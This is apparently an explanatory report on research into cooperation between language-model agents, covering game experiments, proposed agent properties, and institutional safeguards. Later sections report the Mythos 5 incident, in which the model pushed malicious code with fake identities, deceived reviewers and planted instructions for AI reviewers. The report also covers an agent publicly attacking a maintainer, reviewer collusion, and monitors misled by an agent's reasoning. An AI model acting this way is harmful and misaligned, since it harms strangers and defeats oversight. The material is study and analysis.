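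Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. Reputation had a smaller effect, with 62% cooperation for a good reputation and 42% for a bad one. Three older models also responded to their partners, but in a control game where cooperating is the best move whatever the partner does, they cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer models always cooperated. The older models often explained their choices as matching the partner, so some of their apparent reciprocity was habit.

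The newer models differed most in the last round, when the partner could no longer retaliate. With generous partners, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, and cooperated less reliably otherwise. De Melo and colleagues point out that someone who knew which model an agent ran on could use that to decide when to defect. The partners in their study followed fixed scripts, so they couldn't adapt.

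Affonso found a different pattern for Gemini 3 Pro, which cooperated in more than half of games through the ninth round and in none in the tenth and final round. Gemini 3 models' written reasoning mentioned "trust" and "reputation" in the earlier rounds and used words like "defect" in the final one. Someone who watched only the first nine rounds would see a fairly cooperative partner.

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) look for such mismatches in *M3-BENCH* by scoring what agents do, the reasons they give and what they tell their partners. They tested 11 models and 50 people in 24 games, ranging from single choices to games with hidden roles. In the hardest group of games, GPT-5 Pro scored 82 out of 100 for its actions, 92 for its reasoning and 67 for its communication. People scored 81, 78 and 85. The other two reasoning-focused models also scored lower for communication than for reasoning.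 Weak communication is a handicap with strangers, who have to judge an agent partly by what it tells them.

Xie and colleagues also report that models sometimes cooperated while reasoning opportunistically, which a count of cooperative moves would miss. But a model's stated reasons may not be what drives its choices. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the tested models, also judged the reasoning, though Xie and colleagues report that their main conclusions held when they changed the judge.

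### Paying with nothing at stake

In the prisoner's dilemma, a model can look responsive by following a famous strategy. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used a less familiar game in which the model has to work out the right response. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep whatever they haven't paid. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with probability p.

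An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round. If everyone contributes that share, each player keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each can expect to keep 40(1 − p). These amounts are equal at p = 1/2, so the group does best by contributing nothing when the risk is lower and exactly 120 units when it is higher.

Five models each played with copies of themselves at eleven levels of risk, from 0 to 1. Each model also joined five scripted partners who followed a fixed rule, such as always paying nothing or always paying 4. In both of these cases the model does best by paying nothing, because the target is out of reach if the partners pay nothing and is met without the model's help if they pay 4. An agent that doesn't know this might reasonably pay in the early rounds to see what the others do, but that reason no longer applies once the result is certain. The last two columns show payments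 made after that point.

| Model | Paid at zero risk | Groups reaching the target (%) | Average payoff | Wasted with partners who pay 0 | Wasted with partners who pay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98 | 18.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100 | 20.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2 | 10.9 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
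| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100 | 5.0 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

The best possible average payoff was 25.5. Every model except Grok contributed roughly an equal share at all positive levels of risk, and four of the five contributed even at zero risk, when there was no loss to prevent. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, human groups reached the target in half their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. Grok's groups always reached the target, but they continued to contribute afterward, and each player kept only 5 of its 40 units on average.

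The prompt may explain some of this. It described the target as one the group "must" reach and didn't specify what a player should want. With neutral wording, the same four models still paid at zero risk. But when Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own final cash mattered, Claude's zero-risk payment fell to 0.3 and Gemini's to 1.4. Apparently, these two had understood the game but assumed a cooperative goal when none was stated.

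However, stating the goal didn't make most models adjust their payments to the risk. Claude and Gemini still paid about 20 units at both 10% and 90% risk, while GPT-5.6 Luna's payment rose from 7.7 to 20.1. When asked separately which plan had the higher average payoff, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly at each level of risk, then played much as before. A very cautious player might also pay 20 at low risk to avoid losing everything.

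The models did adjust their payments to their partners. For every model except Grok, the type of scripted partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in payments, and the risk explained at most 5%. For a player who always chose the best response, risk would explain half of the variation. The models played perfectly in only 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the best response happened to be the equal share they usually paid.

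### Two units short

Habits that work well among copies of the same model can fail when a single agent running a different model joins. In a ten-round game, six players try to bring a shared pool to 120 units. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributes exactly 2 units every round, while Qwen3-235B usually contributes 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. If five Gemini agents play with one Qwen agent, the Gemini agents contribute 100 units in total and the Qwen agent contributes 18. The pool ends two units short, and all six players may lose everything.

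Huynh and colleagues ran 30 games with this mix, and the group reached the target in only 11. Groups made up only of Gemini had always reached it. Groups made up mostly of Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with a Qwen partner because they tended to contribute slightly more than necessary.

The Qwen agent still finishes ahead of its partners on average. Everyone faces the same risk of losing what they kept in a catastrophe, but Qwen keeps 22 units and the others keep 20. If users switch to whichever model earns the most, this advantage can spread the behaviour that makes groups fail. In a simulation of this process with a population of only six agents, Qwen became the most common model. At 90% risk, groups in the resulting population reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if models had been chosen at random.

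When 30 agents interacted in changing groups, Gemini won instead at moderate and high risk. Groups with many Qwen agents did badly, so Gemini agents in other groups could earn more. Whether a market rewards reliable partners may therefore depend on how widely agents mix.

These results come from a single game, played ten times per condition, with one model from each of five companies. The researchers chose models that companies might run in large numbers, rather than the most capable ones. They didn't show the models the running total, so arithmetic errors may explain some payments into a full pool.

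### Do reasoning models free-ride?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) suggests that better reasoning makes models worse partners. In its experiment, seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to contribute. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally. With all seven agents in one group, each contributed token earned the group 1.6 tokens but returned only 0.23 to the agent that gave it.

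Agents could also choose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and a group without these sanctions. An agent counted as a free rider in any round in which it contributed 5 tokens or fewer. OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview free-rode 69% and 51% of the time, while four conventional models never did. The later o3-mini free-rode 7% of the time at its low reasoning setting, never at medium, and 30% at high.

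Newer reasoning models vary in how they treat partners. GPT-5 Nano almost always defected in Affonso's tests, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated more than any other model. The three reasoning models in the study by de Melo and colleagues cooperated with generous partners more often than the older models did. These results don't show whether the same models would free-ride in a public goods game, because the games were different and cooperation is often the profitable choice in a long prisoner's dilemma with a generous partner.

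Downes and colleagues suggest that better reasoning makes models follow the stated payoffs. GPT-5.2's last-round defections fit this suggestion, but Claude cooperated in the last round even though defecting would have earned it 7 points instead of 5. A developer's training choices seem to matter at least as much as reasoning ability.

### Models as stand-ins for people

Some researchers train cooperative agents with simulated people, so it matters whether the simulated people respond to partners as real people do. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large human experiment with nine freely downloadable language models in place of the people. Each player in a network chose whether to cooperate with all its neighbours or defect against all of them. In each pair of neighbours, two cooperators earned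 7 each, a defector paired with a cooperator earned 10, and all other players earned nothing.

The researchers concentrated on Llama 4 because its average cooperation came closest to the human data. The Llama agents' cooperation fell at first and then levelled off, as in the human experiment. On a grid where each player had four neighbours, people cooperated 37% of the time and Llama agents 29%. Cooperation varied more among individual people, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, than among Llama agents, with 7.

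The agents matched people less well on conditional cooperation, which is how a player's next move depends on what its neighbours have just done. On the grid, the agents' chance of cooperating again after a cooperative move differed from people's by 39 percentage points on average. After a defection, having more cooperative neighbours changed the agents' behaviour in the opposite direction to people's. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players reduced the 39-point gap to 25 points. An AI trained with these agents in place of people would encounter roughly as much cooperation as people show, but it would learn the wrong lessons about what causes it.

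Downes and colleagues argue that such mismatches arise because language models learned to predict text about social life without having anything at stake in it. In their pilot experiment, agents drew supplies from a stock that the instructions described as shared. In one condition, an agent had to draw an average of at least 13.75 units per round to stay solvent, and 13 of 60 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents went bankrupt because they drew slightly too little.

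Drawing more would have harmed nobody, because the simulation granted every request in full. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment therefore contained no real dilemma and can't test their theory. The agents had been told that the stock was shared, so some restraint was reasonable. But they kept to the cooperative role in the description even when this meant they didn't survive.

### The case against toy games

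In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that more prisoner's dilemma experiments are unlikely to show whether advanced agents will be safe. Simple games are easy to interpret but too unlike real situations. In complicated games, it is hard to separate an agent's willingness to cooperate from its general reasoning ability. The 2026 studies support her several other objections to different degrees.

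The concern that framing affects models' choices has the strongest support. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit payoffs to their stories, the share of socially best choices fell by about 11 percentage points on average. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models defected in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. The game's structure was the same in all three versions.

*Memorised games* are also a problem. Classic games appear throughout the text that models learn from, so researchers often disguise them. De Melo and colleagues presented the choices as two projects, Green and Blue, but Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 all still mentioned tit-for-tat in the published sample explanations. Familiarity with tit-for-tat may explain why newer models reciprocate well in the prisoner's dilemma but respond poorly in the shared-pool game, which has no equally famous solution.

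Tilli also warns about *weak goal pursuit*, where a model cooperates because it is bad at pursuing its own interests. Such cooperation could give false reassurance, since a more competent successor might defect. The newer models' perfect score in the control game suggests that this problem is shrinking. But in the shared-pool game, Grok's agents wasted money on a pool that was already full. Their groups still reached the target every time, so counting only successful groups would make this incompetence look like excellent cooperation.

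Her last concern is *test awareness*, since models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Cobben and colleagues used another model to search the written reasoning of ten models for signs of this and found them in only 0.34% of samples, but this method would miss any suspicions the models did not write down.

### Measuring separate properties

Tilli instead proposes breaking cooperation down into properties of individual agents. One line of work would measure how much of a property an agent has, and another would establish how that property affects the outcome when agents interact. For example, agents in the GovSim fishing experiments managed the lake more sustainably after considering what would happen if everybody acted as they did.

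A workshop of researchers produced a list of properties in five groups:

- **Motivation**, such as altruism, spite, patience, and whether an agent favours some partners for irrelevant reasons
- **Understanding itself and others**, including what it assumes about a stranger
- **Communication and commitment**, such as keeping promises, persuading, threatening and deceiving
- **Norms**, including recognising them, following them and sanctioning those who break them
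- **Strategy**, such as looking for mutual gains and resisting exploitation

The list doesn't label properties as good or bad because the same property can be either, depending on whom it affects. For example, an agent that is hard to exploit may be safer for its user to delegate to, but tougher for everyone else to deal with.

Many of these properties involve both a capability, which is what an agent can do, and a propensity, which is what it tends to do. For example, an agent may be able to deceive but rarely do so. The shared-pool experiment showed a harmless version of this gap, since several models could identify the more profitable plan but didn't follow it. A written exam on strategy would have measured their capability but given little information about how they would play.

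Capabilities are likely to grow as models improve, but propensities can move in either direction, as they did between versions of the Google and OpenAI models. Tilli notes that current propensities mostly reflect training for helpful and harmless behaviour. They may therefore be a poor guide to future agents trained for other purposes, such as winning negotiations.

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that models cooperate more with models that represent information in similar ways, across four games including a public goods game. EuroSafeAI summarises a separate study in which models could reliably recognise others from their own family and from well-known families such as GPT and Claude. If agents can tell who their partners are, they could come to treat related agents better than unfamiliar ones, as the hand-written agents in the Melting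 Pot contest did.

### What simulations are still good for

Testing properties one at a time can miss failures that depend on how agents' habits combine. Examined alone, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always contributes its share, and Qwen3-235B contributes 90% of its share. It would be hard to predict from these results that a group of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent will fail in 19 of 30 games, in part because a shortfall of two units in this game is as bad as a shortfall of a hundred.

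Tilli accepts that simulations can be used to check predictions. Researchers would first predict an outcome from the agents' measured properties, then run the simulation. A wrong prediction would show that the list of properties was incomplete. Xie and colleagues defend simple games for a related reason. When cooperation breaks down in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it is much easier to tell whether the agent misread its partner, chose badly or communicated poorly than in an open-ended simulated world.

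Evidence from deployed agents would be a better guide to real behaviour than either method. Affonso notes that Perplexity's shopping assistant already makes purchases and that Amazon's Rufus serves hundreds of millions of customers, but the study tested models in games, not these products. Anthropic's staff market was more realistic because it used real goods and money, but only Claude agents took part. If similar models cooperate more readily, that market may have run more smoothly than one with agents from rival companies would.

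## Whether better social skills make AI systems safer

Two language models blocked a simulated ambulance even though both had learned to pull over for it, because one pulled over to the right and the other to the left. People who favour cooperative AI expect many accidents like this. They can happen without any system being malicious or even selfish, simply because the agents expect different things of each other. An agent that notices the mismatch and adapts can prevent the accident.

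Agents with conflicting interests can fail to cooperate even if each serves its own user faithfully, as *Cooperative AI*, a beginner's guide by a staff member of the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out. In the foundation's proposal for measuring agent properties, Tilli warns that such failures could be catastrophic. She notes that human societies limit them in many ways, from biological traits that favour cooperation to norms, laws and institutions, and that AI agents mostly lack equivalents.

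The agents' character could supply some of what is missing. A reader commenting on the beginner's guide suggests that agents that like to see others succeed would try to turn a prisoner's dilemma into something from which everyone gains. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating instead of defecting always costs a player 1 and gives its partner 2. If an agent values each point its partner earns at α points of its own, it prefers to cooperate when

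2α > 1, or α > 1/2

Two agents that each care about the other more than half as much as about themselves will therefore cooperate, even if they have no contract, don't expect to meet again and have no record of the past. This works well if both agents really do care and their choices affect nobody else.

### Skills that also serve threats

Cooperation draws on understanding, communication and commitment. The beginner's guide says that these abilities sound dangerous, because deception, manipulation and extortion need them too.

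Suppose an agent can shut down a rival's online shop for a day, which would cost the rival 5 and the agent 1. The agent demands 3 to leave the shop alone. If the rival refuses, the agent would lose 1 and gain nothing by carrying out the threat, so the rival has little reason to believe it. But if the agent can bind itself to attack after a refusal, the rival does better to pay 3 than to lose 5. To do this, the agent has to understand what the rival stands to lose, communicate the demand and commit to the threat. With the same abilities, it could make a binding promise to cooperate if its partner does, which would solve a prisoner's dilemma.

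Anthropic (2026) describes on its Alignment Science Blog how an autonomous agent tried something like this outside a laboratory. The agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. When a human maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision.

Defenders of cooperative AI reply that developers are building these abilities anyway. The guide's author sees the field mainly as a way to study the abilities and to pursue differential development, meaning advancing the uses that help cooperation ahead of those that harm it. A commenter suggests starting with skills that reliably reduce conflict, such as surrogate goals.

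In the example above, the shop's owner could design an agent that responds to a threat against some worthless digital picture exactly as it would to a threat against the shop. If the picture is slightly easier to attack, the extortionist has a reason to threaten the picture instead. If bargaining then fails, the extortionist destroys the picture and the shop stays open. A surrogate goal like this limits the damage from failed bargaining but doesn't stop extortion, because the owner still loses 3 if the agent pays.

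Selective development works best for skills that are hard to use against a partner, such as spotting mutual gains or keeping a promise even when doing so is a disadvantage. It is much harder to do with persuasion, the skill that most distinguished the best agents from the baseline in the Concordia contest. Even defensive skills can require risky training. The same commenter points out that an AI would probably learn to recognise liars by training among deceptive agents, and someone would have to build those agents.

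The commenter also suggests that character may limit misuse, because the AI that is best at building trust probably can't also be the best at lying. This is plausible for an agent with one stable character, but language models can play many characters, and swindlers build trust so that people will believe their lies.

Developers may not want to be selective either. Tilli observes that the financial incentives to build agents with some of these properties are strong and the prospects for regulating them are limited. She suggests that in those cases it may be more useful to ask how to reduce the risks once such agents are in use.

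### Cooperation at other people's expense

Caring about a partner can also hurt people outside the interaction. For two petrol stations, cooperating means keeping the price high. Suppose that each station that does so costs motorists 1.5 in total. Compared with a price war, two cooperating stations gain 2 between them and motorists lose 3. (The losses exceed the gains because some people give up trips they would have made at the lower price.) If a station's pricing agent gives weight α to the other station and β to motorists, the value it places on keeping its price high is

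−1 + 2α − 1.5β

An agent that cares about the other station as much as its own but ignores motorists gets +1 from keeping the price high, so it does. If it gives motorists equal weight too, it gets −0.5 from keeping the price high, so it undercuts the other station. Caring equally about the other player solves the prisoner's dilemma for two restaurant-goers, but here it would produce a cartel even if nobody told the agents to collude.

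Evidence from the German petrol stations, the Melting Pot agents that attacked strangers and the language models that favoured similar models suggests that collusion is a realistic concern. But the petrol evidence is indirect and the rest comes from games, so none of it shows language-model agents from rival companies fixing prices in a real market.

A developer could look for such harm by reporting the effects on both outsiders and the players. In the petrol station example, the effect would be +2 for the stations and −3 for motorists. If two assistants each booked one restaurant table instead of all of them, both effects would be positive, because other diners could also find a table.

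This is harder to measure outside a simulation, because investigators need to know what would have happened without the cooperation, and few markets offer a clean comparison. They also have to decide which losses count. Two companies that cooperate to make a better product hurt their competitors, but most people would welcome that cooperation. Competition law has settled which losses count in price-fixing, but testers would have to decide this themselves for many other dealings between AI agents.

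The outsider can also be the agents' own supervisor. In the guide's comments, one reader worries that making AI systems more cooperative could help them collude to defeat an otherwise sound safety scheme. For instance, a company might use one model to review another's code, but the review would be useless if the reviewer protected the model that wrote it. The company could test for this by planting known faults and checking whether the reviewer reports them equally often when the code is by a copy of itself and when it is by a different model. The guide's author replies that the Cooperative AI Foundation already funds research on detecting and preventing collusion.

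### Loyalty to the user

An agent with α above 1/2 cooperates no matter what its partner does, so a selfish partner can exploit it, as greedy strangers exploited prosocial agents in some Melting Pot games.

Reciprocity limits this loss, and an agent can also start small, for example by placing a $50 order with a new supplier before a $5,000 one. Neither precaution helps much in a single large deal.

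The agent's loyalty to its user can also conflict with fairness to a stranger who has done nothing wrong. Suppose a seller would accept $80 for a used bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $160. Any price in between benefits both and gives them a combined gain of $80. A higher price only shifts some of that gain from the buyer to the seller, so an agent that bargains hard for its user doesn't reduce the total as long as they reach a deal.

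Lying can make the pair worse off. Say the seller's agent could get $120 honestly, a gain of $40. Instead it claims that the seller won't accept less than $150, and the buyer walks away 40% of the time. The seller now gains $70 in 60% of cases, or $42 on average, which is $2 more than with honesty. The buyer's average gain falls from $40 to $6, so the pair's total falls from $80 to $48.

A reasonable compromise is to let agents bargain as hard as they like over the price but forbid them to lie. Human lawyers similarly argue for their clients but may not lie to the court. The seller gives up only $2 under this rule, and would benefit from it when buying from someone else. But if only one company adopts the rule, its customers' honest agents will have to deal with dishonest ones, so the rule works better if it applies to everyone.

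Fairness to strangers also doesn't require obeying them. An AI coding assistant may read text in which a stranger has hidden instructions to manipulate it, which is called prompt injection. If the assistant obliges the stranger by following the instructions, it acts against its user's interests, so loyalty to the user is safer in this case.

### The Mythos 5 incident

But an agent can also pursue its task so persistently that it harms strangers. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a small simulated network. AISI had enabled internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The instructions also mistakenly prohibited the intended route.

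*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the model had first tried permitted methods. It then noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and expected the machine to download whatever it uploaded there. It used an anonymity network and a proxy service to get around the sign-up checks, and emailed the maintainers posing as a human user.

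When an outside developer ran some of Mythos 5's code in isolation and warned the maintainers that it was malicious, the model invented another person to vouch for the change. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that when a reviewer pointed out problems, the model called them an "honest mistake", appeared to fix them and tried to covertly reinsert the malicious code. The maintainers never accepted the change, and AISI found no real-world harm.

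This was the most serious of the runs that went wrong. AISI reported in August that it had run the exercise 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. In five of the eight less serious runs, the model tried to plant instructions for AI systems that might review its code.

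It would be useful in honest collaboration to be persuasive, to know what makes a change look trustworthy and to understand how reviewers think. Mythos 5 used these skills on people it had no permission to involve. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" and "a serious failure of alignment" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*).

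### What the model knew

A natural explanation is that Mythos 5 took the maintainer for part of the exercise. It called the people it was attacking "personas" during the incident. AISI's technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident without internet access.

They stopped the transcript just before the model submitted its malicious code. They then gave the model a summary of its work so far, as long-running agents commonly receive, and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Finally, they either let the model continue or asked it directly about its situation.

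Once there were about four additions, Mythos 5 usually wrote that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it attacked just as often, and with all 16 additions it continued in every replay. A section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" greatly reduced the attacks, although the model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

The model often gave bad reasons for doubting that the maintainer was real when asked about it. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of them supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task, but they can't confirm this without information about the model's training.

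Anthropic's replays suggest that the timing matters. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points, but in only 13% when Anthropic edited its earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited transcript showed that the developers were real. Anthropic calls this a kind of "momentum", which helps reconcile the two studies because AISI's replays began when the model was already about to submit the malicious code. The edits also differed, since Anthropic changed the model's own reasoning and AISI added facts to a summary.

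A question-based test of social understanding would have missed the danger, because Mythos 5 could label the attack as wrong. The problem was how it tended to act, which in this case depended on whether it was answering a question or finishing a job.

### Why some models didn't attack

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason given in its written reasoning.

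| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (%) | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | Out of scope or harmful |
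| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both have a perfect score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it couldn't see how to succeed. A more capable model with the same inclinations might attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. If only a lack of skill keeps a model from doing harm, better social skills will make it more dangerous.

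Later Claude models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, starting the attack in 0% to 13% of Anthropic's replays of the original incident. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI can't separate the effect of training from that of test awareness, because the newer models more often suspected that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of its runs.

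GPT-6 Astra's 32% may overstate what it would do to people it believed to be real, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the responses from its tools were fabricated. But Mythos 5 attacked a real person after wrongly deciding that he was simulated, so a model's belief that nobody will get hurt does little to excuse its behavior.

All of this evidence comes from hacking exercises, and Järviniemi and colleagues don't claim that it extends to other situations. A shopping assistant has less reason to treat a stranger as an obstacle, but it might still do so because it has a task to finish.

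### Changing the surroundings

The maintainers stayed safe because their project required someone to approve outside changes and because an outside developer tested the code. Neither protection depended on Mythos 5's character. Developers and governments can improve the surroundings in which agents interact, either instead of improving the agents or in addition to it. The four measures in the last rows of this table affect miscoordination, conflict and collusion differently.

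| Measure | Miscoordination | Conflict | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better social skills | Help most here | Help if partners reciprocate | Can make it easier |
| Verified identity | Shows whose conventions to expect | Lets agents hold a partner to its past | Helps investigators, but also helps colluders find each other |
| Enforceable contracts | Can settle a convention beforehand | Make promises believable | Can hold a cartel together |
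| Reputation records | Reveal a partner's habits | Reward those who cooperate | Help only if outsiders' complaints count |
| Liability | Gives developers a reason to agree on standards | Makes harming a partner expensive | Can remove the profit |

Most of the other measures rely on identity, because agents that can change their names can escape a bad record. Suppose agents in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate with every newcomer. An agent that defects and then takes a new name each round earns 3 per round, while an honest agent earns 2. Cheating is therefore more profitable whenever a new name costs less than 1. A market can make names more expensive or trust newcomers less, but both also burden honest newcomers.

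Mythos 5 got around GitHub's identity checks and then used a false identity to improve its reputation. A record of endorsements is weak evidence if one agent can write all of them.

Contracts suit conflicts between parties who can describe what they want and check whether they got it. They are less useful for the many small adjustments that colleagues make for each other, because nobody could list these in advance. Petrol stations could also use a contract to commit each other to a high price, so courts have to refuse to enforce some contracts.

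Reputation records allow cooperation between agents that will never meet again, as they did in the gossip experiments. But two petrol stations that collude to keep prices high could rate each other as perfectly reliable partners. The record would show a problem only if motorists could contribute to it.

Liability is the measure that most directly protects outsiders, since it makes those who profit from a harm pay for it. In the earlier example, each petrol station gains 1 from colluding to keep prices high and costs motorists 1.5. If motorists recover their losses with probability q, each station can expect to pay 1.5q, so collusion is unprofitable only when q is above 2/3. With triple damages, which American antitrust law allows, q only has to exceed 2/9. Damages have to be larger to deter harms that victims are less likely to notice.

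Someone also has to be responsible when an AI system causes harm. The Record reports that the recent incidents have raised questions about liability, disclosure standards and containment. If Mythos 5 had done damage, the victims could have blamed Anthropic, which trained the model, or AISI, which wrote the faulty instructions and switched off the safeguards. It would be even harder to establish who caused what if agents from several companies were involved.

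### Agents and institutions together

A developer can improve the social skills of only its own agents, while institutions such as rules and records also constrain agents whose developers made no such effort. This is a strong reason not to rely on social skills alone. Institutions also work without anyone knowing whether an agent follows norms out of kindness or only to avoid penalties. Tilli notes that this distinction matters when testing an agent, because one that is only avoiding penalties may stop following norms when it expects to escape them.

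Capable agents can also defeat the institutions meant to restrain them. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its generally available model Fable 5 would have flagged the GitHub attack immediately. But Järviniemi and colleagues cite a separate incident in which one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. An agent can persuade a monitor that relies on its explanations, just as it can persuade a human reviewer.

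AISI responded mainly by changing the test environment. It has committed to running such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI is also building real-time monitoring and has searched about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour. These measures suit a laboratory better than a market, where a shopping agent needs internet access to do its job.

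Institutions in an open market have to leave agents much freedom, and they depend on the participants' help to work. Reviews are useful only if customers write honest ones, and someone has to speak up when a stranger misbehaves, even with nothing to gain. The outside developer who tested Mythos 5's code did this for the maintainers, and Tilli's list of properties to measure includes whether AI agents would do the same.
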